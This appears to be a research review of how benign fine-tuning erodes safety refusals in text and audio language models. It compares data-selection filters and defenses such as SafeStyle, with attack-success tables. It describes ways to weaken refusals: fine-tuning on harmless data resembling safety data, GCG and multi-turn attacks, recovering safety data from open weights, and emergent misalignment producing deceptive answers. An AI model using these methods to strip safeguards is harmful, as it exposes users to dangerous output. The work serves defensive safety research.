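Speech lets researchers separate kinds of similarity that written text mixes together. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) used harmless spoken questions to fine-tune three models that accept spoken requests. They selected the questions by their distance from harmful spoken requests, measured either in meaning, using transcripts, or in sound, using an encoder sensitive to voice and recording conditions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after training on a quarter of the questions.

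| Model | Before training | Random | Nearest in meaning | Nearest in sound | Farthest in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 87.1% | 34.6% | 3.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 23.5% | 5.2% |

The researchers read through the nearest questions and could not distinguish them from random ones. Yet in Kimi-Audio, the nearest quarter raised ASR to 87.1%, while the farthest quarter lowered it slightly. The last figure for Qwen2.5-Omni may be a copying error, because it equals the random figure exactly, as does the corresponding figure on a second benchmark.

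Similarity in meaning mattered most for Kimi-Audio, while similarity in sound mattered most for Qwen2.5-Omni. For Audio Flamingo 3, the questions nearest in sound to the harmful requests actually lowered the attack success rate. Roh and colleagues attribute these differences to the components that convert audio into input for the language model, some of which discard most information about the voice. The result for sound may be partly an artifact, because a single speech synthesizer produced all the harmful requests and the questions nearest to them may simply have sounded synthetic.

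Training Audio Flamingo 3 on recordings of the questions closest in meaning to harmful prompts raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 7.7% to 20.2%, but training it on their transcripts lowered ASR to 2.1%. The words were the same, so the text alone can't determine the risk. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the transcripts weakened refusals more than the recordings did.

### Filtering nearly a million instructions

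Most of these experiments selected data from Alpaca or Dolly, which are small by current standards. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 and removed the riskiest 20% to create SafeTulu.

The obstacle at this scale is the size of the gradients, which contain one number for every weight. The researchers' method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses them in three steps:

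1. It computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the model, which avoids most of the backward calculation.
2. It uses fixed random matrices to shrink each layer's gradient to a grid of 32 by 32 numbers. Random projection of this kind roughly preserves the similarity between gradients.
3. It approximates the grid by the product of two lists of 32 numbers, $u$ and $v$, so that each layer needs 64 stored numbers instead of 1,024.

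The similarity between examples $a$ and $b$ is then a sum over layers:

$$s(a,b) = \sum_{\ell} \left(u_\ell^a \cdot u_\ell^b\right)\left(v_\ell^a \cdot v_\ell^b\right)$$

Reddy and colleagues compared each Tulu example with clusters of 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset and removed the 20% that were most similar. The calculation took about an hour on eight GPUs with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They then trained several models on the remaining 80% and tested them with GCG, a standard automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request.

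| Data removed | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% rated least safe by a language model | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% with the highest gradient score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| 20% chosen by SimpleLoRIF | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SimpleLoRIF gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in every model. It also gave the lowest ASR under a second attack that spreads a harmful request over a conversation, with reductions of 3 to 7 points. Scores on math, coding and medical tests mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. The rate of unnecessary refusals mostly did too, so the models hadn't just learned to refuse more of everything.

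The content-based filter barely helped, but it was a fairly weak baseline. It used a language model to rate each example from 0 to 5 on general suitability and broke ties at random. It removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of the three math collections, as we would expect if nearly all math examples tied. Once it had removed the examples with unsafe content, it was probably removing data at random. It did better when it removed only 10% of the data, reducing Llama's ASR from 38.0% to 35.0%.

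SimpleLoRIF also stops helping when too much data is removed. For the same Llama model, ASR was 33.7% after removing 10% of the data and 30.3% after removing 20%, but it rose to 39.0% at 40%. A developer would need to find the right amount by experiment.

It is harder to say why SimpleLoRIF works. It compares examples only with unsafe answers and doesn't subtract their similarity to refusals, a step that He and colleagues found essential. Their score, which includes that step, helped much less in this test. One possible reason is that SimpleLoRIF uses the whole answer instead of its first ten tokens. Another is that it compares each example with many clusters of harmful answers instead of a single average.

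Without the subtraction, the filter also removed a lot of safety data, including 39.4% of the examples from WildJailbreak and 41.0% of those from a similar collection. For example, it removed a harmful request with a one-line refusal but kept a longer refusal that offered an alternative. This is the problem with example D above, whose gradient strengthens refusals but still has a positive product with the gradients of harmful answers. Because so much of the removed data was safety data, the improvement can't be credited entirely to the removal of ordinary instructions.

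### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Reddy and colleagues also checked whether they could use gradients to connect training data to harm on an entirely different subject. Their test case was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to write code with security flaws can make it give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025.

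The test used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. For two models already trained on the insecure code, the researchers collected harmful answers to ordinary questions. They then measured how similar each code example's gradient was to the gradients of those answers. They reported the AUC, which is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. An AUC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation.

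| Model | AUC before training on insecure code | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The result for Mistral shows that texts on unrelated subjects can have similar gradients, so training on flawed code changes the model's weights in a similar direction to training on malicious advice. The effect in Qwen was much weaker.

But the connection was close to chance in both models before the training, and in Mistral it was reversed. A developer who had used this method to screen the code beforehand would have learned almost nothing. The method looks more useful for tracing harm to its source afterwards than for preventing it. The SafeTulu scores did come from a model without such training, but the task was easier there because general instructions and harmful answers are both replies to users' requests.

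### What the removed examples look like

Reddy and colleagues compared the removed and retained examples within each part of Tulu 3. In one math collection, SimpleLoRIF removed solutions containing Python error messages 1.71 times as often as the average example. In another collection, it removed requests to "write a Python function" at 1.74 times the average rate and calculus problems at about half the average rate. It also removed word problems solved by simple arithmetic more often than those solved by algebra, and English conversations more often than those in other languages.

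Directness may be a common factor, since training on immediate, uncomplicated answers may strengthen a general habit of complying. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the eleven largest parts. The researchers call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". Their caution is reasonable, since SimpleLoRIF removed only 7.9% of the collection that contained the Python errors. Even at 1.71 times that rate, about 86% of the solutions with errors stayed in.

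Requests for lists, which are prominent among the risky Alpaca examples, do not appear among the reported patterns. Surface form thus seems to be a useful sign of risk in some datasets and a poor one in others. A developer could find many of the risky Alpaca examples by searching for numbered answers. Searching Tulu 3 for error messages would mostly find examples that SimpleLoRIF had kept, and reading the spoken questions would not help at all. The risky examples resemble harmful ones in how a model processes them, and this similarity only sometimes coincides with a visible format.

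A visible format that goes with a high score may not be what weakens refusals. For lists, He and colleagues tested this by rewriting the answers and retraining. For Tulu 3, Reddy and colleagues suggest a similar test, removing only the solutions with Python errors and retraining to see whether the attack success rate falls.

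## When later training data resemble the original safety data

Most methods for finding risky harmless examples compare them with harmful answers. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, instead compared later training data with the safety data that had taught the model to refuse. They trained models on different safety data, fine-tuned them on the same tasks, and found that the attack success rate (ASR) was usually higher when the safety data resembled the task data. For example, after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, Llama-2-13B had an ASR of 80.33% with the safety data most similar to the summaries and 70.00% with the least similar. But much of this gap seems to have existed before the fine-tuning, which weakens the evidence that similarity makes refusals easier to lose.

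### A cluster of similar questions

He et al. had found that the Alpaca examples closest to harmful ones were mostly lists. Hsiung et al. suspected that such examples did damage because they resembled one another. They computed Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations for the Alpaca examples and sorted them into 20 clusters with k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points. Each cluster contained a different question format. They fine-tuned the model on 100 random examples from a cluster of list questions, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy.

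These examples did 15.7% more damage to refusals than the 100 Alpaca examples closest to harmful ones. A cluster from Dolly, which included questions about which musicians are DJs and which are singers, did 16.3% more damage than the Dolly examples closest to harmful ones. Researchers can therefore find very damaging data without harmful examples to compare it with.

The researchers also tested whether these examples were in Llama's original training data. They used Min-K% Prob, which looks at the least probable words in a text, since a text that a model was trained on usually contains few words to which the model assigns very low probability. The test gave no sign that the examples had been in Llama's training data.

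However, the researchers already knew that lists were damaging when they picked the list cluster. A better test of whether similarity within a dataset matters would be to fine-tune on each of the 20 clusters and check whether the tighter ones did more damage. The result also doesn't involve the original safety data. Hsiung and colleagues then proposed that lists weaken refusals because they resemble the safety data, but Meta has not published those data for Llama-2-Chat, so they had to train their own chat models to test this.

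### Choosing safety data by similarity

The main experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama-2 base model on 52,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. This model had no safety training, and they used its activations to measure similarity.
2. They took 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and paired them with Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies, which were typically refusals.
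3. For each later task, they ranked these safety examples by similarity to the task data and selected the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar, the same number of the least similar, and the same number at random.
4. They trained new base models on the UltraChat conversations together with one of these subsets.
5. They fine-tuned the resulting chat models on the task and tested them with harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a benchmark by Qi and colleagues. A moderation model judged the answers.

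The similarity of a safety example $z'$ to a task is its average cosine similarity to the task's examples:

$$\text{sim}(z') = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{task}}|}\sum_{z \in D_{\text{task}}} \frac{f(z)\cdot f(z')}{\lVert f(z)\rVert\,\lVert f(z')\rVert}$$

Here $D_{\text{task}}$ is the task data and $f(z)$ is the model's final activation at the last token of the answer in example $z$. Suppose a task has three examples. One safety example has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to each of them, and another has similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The first ranks higher because its average is 0.5 and the second's is 0.4, although the second is much closer to one of the task examples. For a dataset as varied as Alpaca, the average may therefore be a poor measure of whether a safety example resembles any particular part of the data.

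The larger subsets also differ less than their names suggest, because the top 5,000 and bottom 5,000 of the 7,774 examples share 2,226 examples, nearly half of each subset.

Two of the four later tasks, the list cluster and Pure Bad, had only 100 examples each. Pure Bad paired harmful requests with compliant answers. Hsiung and colleagues class both tasks as harmful, although the lists are harmful only because they weaken refusals. The two benign tasks were Alpaca, with 52,000 examples, and SAMSum, with 16,000 chat conversations and their summaries.

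### Fifteen of sixteen comparisons

The table gives attack success rates (ASR) for the two Llama models. Each cell lists the rates with the most similar, random, and least similar safety data, in that order.

| Later task | Safety examples | Llama-2-7B (%) | Llama-2-13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 7.0 / 6.7 / 6.7 | 16.7 / 11.3 / 10.3 |
| None | 1,000 | 21.7 / 21.7 / 21.3 | 30.0 / 28.7 / 24.7 |
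| Lists | 5,000 | 74.3 / 72.7 / 71.7 | 70.3 / 69.7 / 67.3 |
| Lists | 1,000 | 78.3 / 77.0 / 76.7 | 78.7 / 73.7 / 71.0 |
| Pure Bad | 5,000 | 67.0 / 66.7 / 69.7 | 80.7 / 78.3 / 76.3 |
| Pure Bad | 1,000 | 76.7 / 76.3 / 76.3 | 89.3 / 84.0 / 77.7 |
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7 / 41.3 / 39.7 | 52.8 / 53.3 / 48.7 |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3 / 56.3 / 45.3 | 56.0 / 59.3 / 50.3 |
| SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0 / 36.7 / 35.7 | 80.3 / 76.3 / 70.0 |
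| SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0 / 48.7 / 47.7 | 85.7 / 80.0 / 77.0 |

After fine-tuning, models with the most similar safety data did worse than those with the least similar in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was the 7B model with 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuned on Pure Bad. Hsiung and colleagues report a gap of up to 10.33 points, the largest for a benign task in this table. The gap was slightly larger, at 11.7 points, for the 13B model with 1,000 safety examples after fine-tuning on Pure Bad. The researchers also tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and the gap reached 20 points in the 2B model after fine-tuning on SAMSum (88.33% against 68.33%).

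The researchers conclude that similar safety data "consistently" produce less robust refusals, but many of the differences are small. The percentages move in steps of a third of a point, which implies a test of about 300 requests. At that size, a rate near 70% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Five of the eight gaps for the 7B model are 3 points or less, and the tables do not show how much the rates would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

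The results for random subsets also don't fully fit the claim. If similarity were responsible, their ASR should fall between those of the high- and low-similarity subsets, but after training on Alpaca it was the highest of the three in three of the four Llama comparisons and both Gemma-2-9B comparisons. This might be because average similarity means little for a dataset as varied as Alpaca.

Still, 15 of 16 results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. The researchers also repeated the 7B experiments with two defenses that mix safety examples into the later training data, and the least similar safety data gave a lower ASR in all 16 comparisons. The two kinds of safety data evidently differ in some way that affects refusals.

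### Gaps that existed before fine-tuning

The difference may reflect how safe the models were before the later training, rather than how well their refusals survived it. A summary diagram by Hsiung and colleagues shows the models starting out equally safe. This is true of Llama-2-7B, but the 13B models with 5,000 safety examples started at 16.67% and 10.33%.

Each task had its own subsets, and the published starting rates are averages over the four tasks, so the fairest comparison is with the average after fine-tuning. The table below shows how much higher ASR was with the most similar safety data than with the least similar, rounded to whole percentage points.

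| Model | Safety examples | Gap before fine-tuning | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5,000 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,000 | 5 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5,000 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,000 | 2 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 | 7 | 3 |

The gap grew in five rows and shrank in three. It averaged 4.5 points before fine-tuning and 6.0 points after, so most of it was there from the start. Even the difference between 80.33% and 70.00% may reflect no extra loss of refusals, because the odds of a harmful answer were about 1.75 times as high with the most similar safety data both before and after the model trained on SAMSum. The best evidence for an effect of similarity comes from Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 safety examples, where the gap grew by 11 points, and from Llama-2-7B, where the models started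 equal.

Choosing safety examples by similarity also changes what the model learns about refusing. The examples least like an ordinary task may be more blatantly harmful, or closer to the requests in HEx-PHI, and so teach refusals that hold up better on that test. To separate this effect from similarity, researchers could fine-tune each model on the other tasks as well. If similarity matters, a model whose safety data resemble Alpaca should lose more refusals after fine-tuning on Alpaca than on SAMSum, and a model whose safety data resemble SAMSum should show the opposite pattern. Any general difference in the quality of the safety data would cancel out, as differences between lists and poems did in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. The researchers already had the models for this test, but their tables only include results for each model on the task used to choose its safety data.

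### How later training could overwrite refusals

The proposed explanation is that the model learns to refuse from a narrow range of examples. If later training data fall within that range, the model overfits to them and the new answers replace the refusals. The refusals are more likely to persist when the later data fall outside that range.

A simplified case shows why similar activations could have this effect. Suppose that only the model's last layer changes during training. This layer turns an activation into a score for every possible next token. One training step of size $\eta$ on a task example $z$, where the next token should be $y$, changes the scores for a safety example $z'$ by

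$$\Delta s(z') = \eta\,\big(f(z)\cdot f(z')\big)\,\big(e_y - p(z)\big)$$

where $f$ is now the activation just before that token, $e_y$ is a list with 1 for token $y$ and 0 for all the others, and $p(z)$ is the list of probabilities that the model currently gives each token. If the two activations are unrelated, their dot product is 0 and the safety example is unaffected. If they are similar, the score of $y$ goes up for the safety example too. When $y$ is the "1" that begins a list, it competes with the "I" that begins "I cannot".

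The same formula implies that a similar example would strengthen the refusal if its answer were also a refusal. A similar request overwrites a refusal only when it is paired with a different kind of answer. This is why safety examples can protect refusals when developers mix them into later training, even though they closely resemble the original safety data.

Hsiung and colleagues' measure is not ideal for detecting this. It uses activations at the last token of an answer, but a refusal usually begins at the first token. It also combines the request with the answer, so a high score doesn't show which was similar. A more direct test would sort harmful requests by their similarity to the later task and check whether the model stops refusing the most similar ones first.

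Guo and colleagues provide some evidence on conflicting answers. They ranked harmless examples by gradient conflict, or how strongly their gradients opposed those from safety training. Under one ranking method, fine-tuning on the 100 examples with the least conflict gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 54.20%, compared with 83.00% for 100 random examples. Avoiding conflict helped, but the model still answered over half of the harmful requests. They conclude that ordinary drift in the weights is enough to cause the damage, and that conflict affects how severe it is.

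The results for Llama-2-13B are similar. Even with the least similar safety data, fine-tuning on SAMSum raised ASR from about 10% to 70%. Even if similarity explained the whole remaining gap of 10 points, it would account for a small part of the increase.

### Damage without similarity

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that overlap between datasets can't fully explain why tasks that look alike have such different effects on safety. They propose an explanation based on curvature, meaning how the gradient changes as the weights move.

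They start from the observation that safety seems to depend on relatively few directions in the space of all possible weight changes. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the loss of safe behavior is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's answers to safety-related prompts are to each direction of change. If 1,000 directions mattered in a model with 7 billion weights, a random change would have only about one part in 7 million of its squared length in those directions. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task should then be almost harmless.

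But fine-tuning takes many steps, and Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, curvature bends the path of training toward the sensitive directions even if the first steps avoid them. The distance moved in those directions grows at least in proportion to $\gamma t^2$, where $t$ is training time and $\gamma$ is the strength of the bending. The loss of safe behavior depends on the square of that distance, so it grows at least in proportion to $\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$, where $\lambda$ is the sensitivity. Doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound by 16.

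This would explain why refusals can seem stable and then fail quickly. However, the proof covers only early training and assumes the model starts out perfectly safe, which is not true of real chat models.

The two explanations are also compatible if overlap makes the damage worse without being necessary for it. Springer and colleagues write that better data curation can't fix the problem, but the strength of the bending depends on the task and therefore on its data. They cite an earlier study in which overlap between fine-tuning data and safety data accelerated the drift.

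### Keeping safety data private

Hsiung and colleagues recommend that developers keep their safety data confidential. An attacker who has the safety data could deliberately weaken refusals by fine-tuning the model on harmless-looking data that closely resemble them.

Keeping the safety data secret probably gives little protection. An attacker who can fine-tune a model freely doesn't need examples that resemble the safety data, since 100 openly harmful examples left every Llama model in the experiment with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 64%. Secrecy could matter more for a commercial fine-tuning service that screens out harmful data. But the list examples, which the researchers selected without using the safety data, would pass such a screen, and they raised ASR to between 67% and 79% in the Llama models with safety training.

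Developers may also be unable to keep the data secret once they release a model's weights. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero and Gu (2025) recovered significant amounts of the data used in later training stages, including safety data, from the models themselves. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) prompted OLMo 2 to write its own safety-related requests and answer them. They compared the results with the model's real safety data using MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are, with a maximum score of 1. The generated answers scored 0.646, while those in three public safety datasets averaged 0.244.

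Keeping safety data secret hinders people who fine-tune models with good intentions. A common way to preserve refusals is to mix the original safety data into the new training data, but developers rarely publish the safety data, even for models with public weights. Public substitutes can make harmful answers more frequent. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five ordinary tasks, it gave harmful answers to an average of 6.28% of test requests. Mixing in the public dataset BeaverTails with its original answers raised this to 31.60%, which they attribute to low-quality examples in the dataset. Hsiung and colleagues avoided that problem by replacing the answers with Llama's own.

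Keeping the data confidential would also make overlap harder to study. Fang and colleagues could test the original safety data of only one of their four models, OLMo 2.

### Matching models to tasks

The other recommendation is that companies offering fine-tuning as a service keep several chat models, each trained on different safety data. When a customer uploads a dataset, the provider would compare it with each model's safety data and fine-tune the model whose safety data are least similar. If every model's safety data were too similar to the dataset, the provider could refuse the job.

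Measuring the similarity between datasets takes little compute, but training the models takes a lot. Hsiung and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight GPUs to train a single small chat model, and a commercial model requires far more. The provider would also need to test its choice of safety data for each kind of task, because safety data that are unlike one customer's data may closely resemble another's.

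Safety data that differ from the later training data could leave gaps in what the model refuses. If a company wants a model to answer medical questions, the model with the lowest similarity would be the one whose safety data least resemble medical questions, so it may have learned fewer refusals for harmful medical requests. Wei and colleagues described this problem as mismatched generalization. HEx-PHI covers harmful requests in general, so a model could have a low attack success rate (ASR) on it but a high ASR on requests that resemble the company's task.

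Selecting safety data by similarity also means leaving some out. Hsiung and colleagues trained versions of their four models on all 7,774 safety examples, including those most similar to the later task. In seven of eight comparisons after the two benign tasks, these versions had a lower ASR than versions trained on only the 5,000 least similar examples. For Llama-2-13B after SAMSum, the ASR was 53.33% with all the examples and 70.00% with the 5,000. A provider with a single safety dataset would usually do better training on all of it.

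## Adding refusal examples in the same style as the training data

Fine-tuning on poems raised the attack success rate (ASR) most on harmful requests for poems. If the poem style has become a cue for answering, then adding refusals of harmful poem requests to the training data should weaken that cue more than adding the same number of refusals in other styles. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a defense they call SafeStyle. Adding fifty refusals in the matching style kept ASR below its original level in all three of their models, whereas ordinary refusals often removed only part of the increase. On general instruction sets, however, matching the style made little difference.

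### Fifty refusals among 10,000 answers

Xiao and colleagues took the refusals for SafeStyle from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). Bianchi's team had randomly selected 2,000 questions from a public collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, then used GPT-3.5 to turn the questions into instructions and write safe answers, most of which were refusals. Xiao's team rewrote 50 of these instructions in the style of the fine-tuning data and mixed them into 10,000 harmless examples, one for every 200.

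They chose this recipe after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on lists or poems together with 50 refusals in various styles. After list training, refusals in their original wording and refusals with the style removed both lowered ASR. But only refusals in the matching style fully preserved the model's safety after both list and poem training, and their advantage was greater for poems. Adding more refusals lowered ASR further but made the model's lists worse.

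The simple model of a style cue, in which the log-odds of answering are $b + w_s s - w_h h$, suggests why matching the training style helps. One training step of size $\eta$ on a refusal changes each weight involved by $\eta p$, where $p$ is the current probability of answering that request. A refusal in the training style lowers $b$ and the style weight $w_s$ and raises the harm weight $w_h$, so the log-odds of answering a harmful request in that style fall by $3\eta p$. A refusal in another style does not change $w_s$, so those log-odds fall by only $2\eta p$.

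The difference in $p$ probably matters more. Suppose the tuned model answers 40% of harmful requests for poems but only 5% of plainly worded ones. A step on a poem refusal then changes the log-odds by $1.2\eta$, while a step on a plain refusal changes them by only $0.1\eta$, mainly because the model already refuses most plain requests.

A successful repair doesn't prove that the style had become a cue. Training on examples that resemble the test usually improves the result, so poem refusals might have helped anyway. It would have been more informative to find that ordinary refusals worked just as well as matched ones, because then the style could hardly have mattered much.

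### Ordinary and paraphrased refusals

Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 100 to 2,000 of their safety examples. Adding 100 made harmful answers less common, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed. The models complied with harmful instructions more often when the requests in the safety examples were left as the original questions, such as how to break into a house, than when they were phrased as instructions. An equal mixture of both forms worked about as well as instructions alone.

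Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, had another language model paraphrase the safety examples to mimic the user's data. They found that ordinary fine-tuning on seven datasets with fixed answers, such as multiple-choice questions, did not make Llama-2-7B-Chat follow harmful instructions, so they tested the defense on deliberately altered versions of the data, which looked harmless but trained the model to obey. In one test, GPT-3.5 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 56.0% without safety data, 23.9% with 10% ordinary safety data and 0% with 10% paraphrased safety data. With Llama, even 1% of paraphrased data usually brought ASR below 5%. These results support matching the safety examples to the format of the user's data, but they come from deliberate attacks and may not apply when fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident.

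Xiao and colleagues compared SafeStyle with both methods and with three defenses that add no refusals. One freezes the layers of the model that seem most important for safety. Another, from Qi and colleagues' work on shallow safety alignment, limits how far fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of an answer. The last adds a safety prompt, but only after fine-tuning.

### Why the prompt template matters

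The safety-prompt method comes from *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). A prompt template is the fixed text around a user's message, and it may include an instruction to be safe. Developers normally use the same template during training and deployment, because changing it can make the model worse at its task. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with various templates and tested each version on 400 blunt harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for two of the templates.

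| Template in training | Plain template in use | Safety prompt in use |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.1% |

Refusals weakened most when the model was trained and used with the same template, as they did when styles matched in the experiment with lists and poems. The effect of matching, calculated in the same way, is (11.0 − 1.1) + (18.1 − 6.8), or about 21 percentage points. Training with the safety prompt left the model less safe than never using one. The prompt accompanied thousands of math problems that the model answered, so it probably became a cue for answering.

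Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards. This lowered accuracy on math problems to 30.0%, compared with 33.5% when the safety prompt was present throughout. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same change lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 27.0% to 4.5%.

They also tested ordinary refusals by mixing all of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples into the math data. With the plain template, ASR on the blunt requests fell from 11.0% to 0.3%. On 100 harmful requests that began like math problems, it fell only from 22% to 14%, still above the 4% measured before fine-tuning. The refusals evidently protected the model less when a harmful request resembled the fine-tuning data. But all 100 requests ended in much the same way, so their subject could also explain the weaker protection.

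### Results for six styles

The table gives the change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's ASR, in percentage points, on harmful requests in the same style as the fine-tuning data. The last column is the average rise in the style score across the six styles.

| Defense | List | Poem | News | Legal | Shakespeare | Code | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +34.2 | +56.7 | +13.2 | +36.0 | +9.4 |
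| Ordinary refusals | −3.2 | +16.6 | +4.5 | +9.6 | −6.9 | −1.7 | +9.4 |
| Paraphrased refusals | −2.2 | +22.4 | +7.3 | +8.6 | −4.9 | −2.4 | +9.1 |
| Safety prompt only in use | +2.0 | +11.2 | +17.2 | +31.0 | −26.8 | −4.0 | +6.3 |
| Frozen layers | +15.5 | +25.3 | +26.2 | +31.8 | −13.6 | +24.9 | +7.2 |
| Limits on first tokens | +0.5 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −6.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +6.6 |
| SafeStyle | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.2 | −8.6 | −34.0 | −8.4 | +8.9 |

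SafeStyle had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in every column and in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and style, the exception being Gemma on code. For poems, adding ordinary refusals removed more than half of the increase in Llama's ASR, and matching the refusals' style to the training data removed the rest. The gap for poems was also large when two other models judged the responses.

For lists, ordinary refusal examples worked almost as well as style-matched ones, and the two scored the same under one of the other judges. This is probably because the ordinary safety data already include requests for lists, such as a list of the worst insults. Style-matched refusals may be needed only for styles that are rare in the safety data.

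In the legal results, ordinary refusals eliminated the 52.3-point increase in ASR on harmful requests in their original wording, leaving it 0.5 points below its starting level. On requests in legal style, ASR was still 9.6 points above its starting level. Most of the damage was therefore general and could be eliminated without matched refusals, but some was specific to legal style.

In the Shakespearean style, SafeStyle lowered Llama's ASR by 34.0 points from its level before any fine-tuning. The model must have learned something new from the refusals, since it had no earlier safety in that style to restore. This fits the idea that the original safety data had a gap.

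It is less clear why paraphrased refusals did no better than ordinary ones, given how well they worked for Eiras and colleagues. The paraphrasing model has to infer the user's style, while SafeStyle adds a known phrase, so some paraphrases may not have matched the style.

Limiting the first few tokens kept Llama's ASR within about one point of its original level, or below it, in every style. This worked without any refusals, which suggests that much of the damage comes through the opening of the answer. But the model also learned less of the style. After legal training, Qwen's style score rose by 11.5 points with this defense and by 29.7 with SafeStyle. The defense also failed in one case, where Gemma's ASR on Shakespearean requests rose by 26.7 points, more than with no defense.

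### Mixed styles in real instruction data

Real instruction sets usually mix several styles. For these sets, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the style patterns from the instructions, sampled ten common bigrams from the patterns, and had GPT-4o work one or more of them into each of the 50 safety examples. The table shows the change in ASR, in percentage points, on harmful requests in their original wording.

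| Model | Fine-tuning data | No defense | Ordinary refusals | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dolly | +29.5 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Alpaca | +17.8 | +4.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | +41.6 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | +4.8 | −0.8 | −4.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Dolly | +33.8 | −5.2 | −5.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Alpaca | −0.3 | −4.5 | −5.7 |

SafeStyle did better every time, but by an average of only 2.2 points and at most 5.8. With Dolly, ordinary refusals kept ASR from rising by 30 to 42 points, and matching the style lowered it by less than one point more. The models started with a low ASR on these requests, which left little room for improvement. Still, whether the fine-tuning data contained refusals seems to have mattered much more than the refusals' style. A developer with varied data would gain most by adding any good refusals, while one whose data all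 share an unusual format would have more reason to match that format.

Other properties of the safety examples may matter as much as style. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) selected clear refusals that covered many categories of harm. Training with 150 of them gave an average harmfulness score of 1.19, compared with 1.48 for a random selection and 2.37 without safety data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adapted the answers instead of the requests, using refusals rewritten in the model's own style.

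A small number of refusals may not be enough if the fine-tuning data are harmful. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) added 500 safe examples to such a dataset, and the attack success rate on one test was still 84.5%. Limiting changes to tokens related to safety reduced it to 1.0%.

### Refusing harmless requests

Adding refusals in a style could also make a model refuse harmless requests in that style. Xiao and colleagues did not count such refusals, but frequent refusals would have lowered the style scores. For poems, Llama's score rose by 16.6 points with SafeStyle and 16.8 without a defense, so the model can't have refused many of the harmless requests. This is expected when harmless examples outnumber refusals by 200 to 1. The scores are less informative about harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one for a poem about killing weeds, because the general test set used to compute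 them probably contains few such requests.

If too many of the training examples in a style are refusals, a model can learn to refuse requests because of their style. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on refusals of harmful requests disguised in the style of jailbreaks also refused 74% to 84% of harmless requests with similar disguises. Adding an equal number of harmless examples in the same style reduced this to 30% to 51%. The attack success rate for disguised harmful requests rose only from 2.1% to 5.1% with the better of two ways of choosing the refusals.

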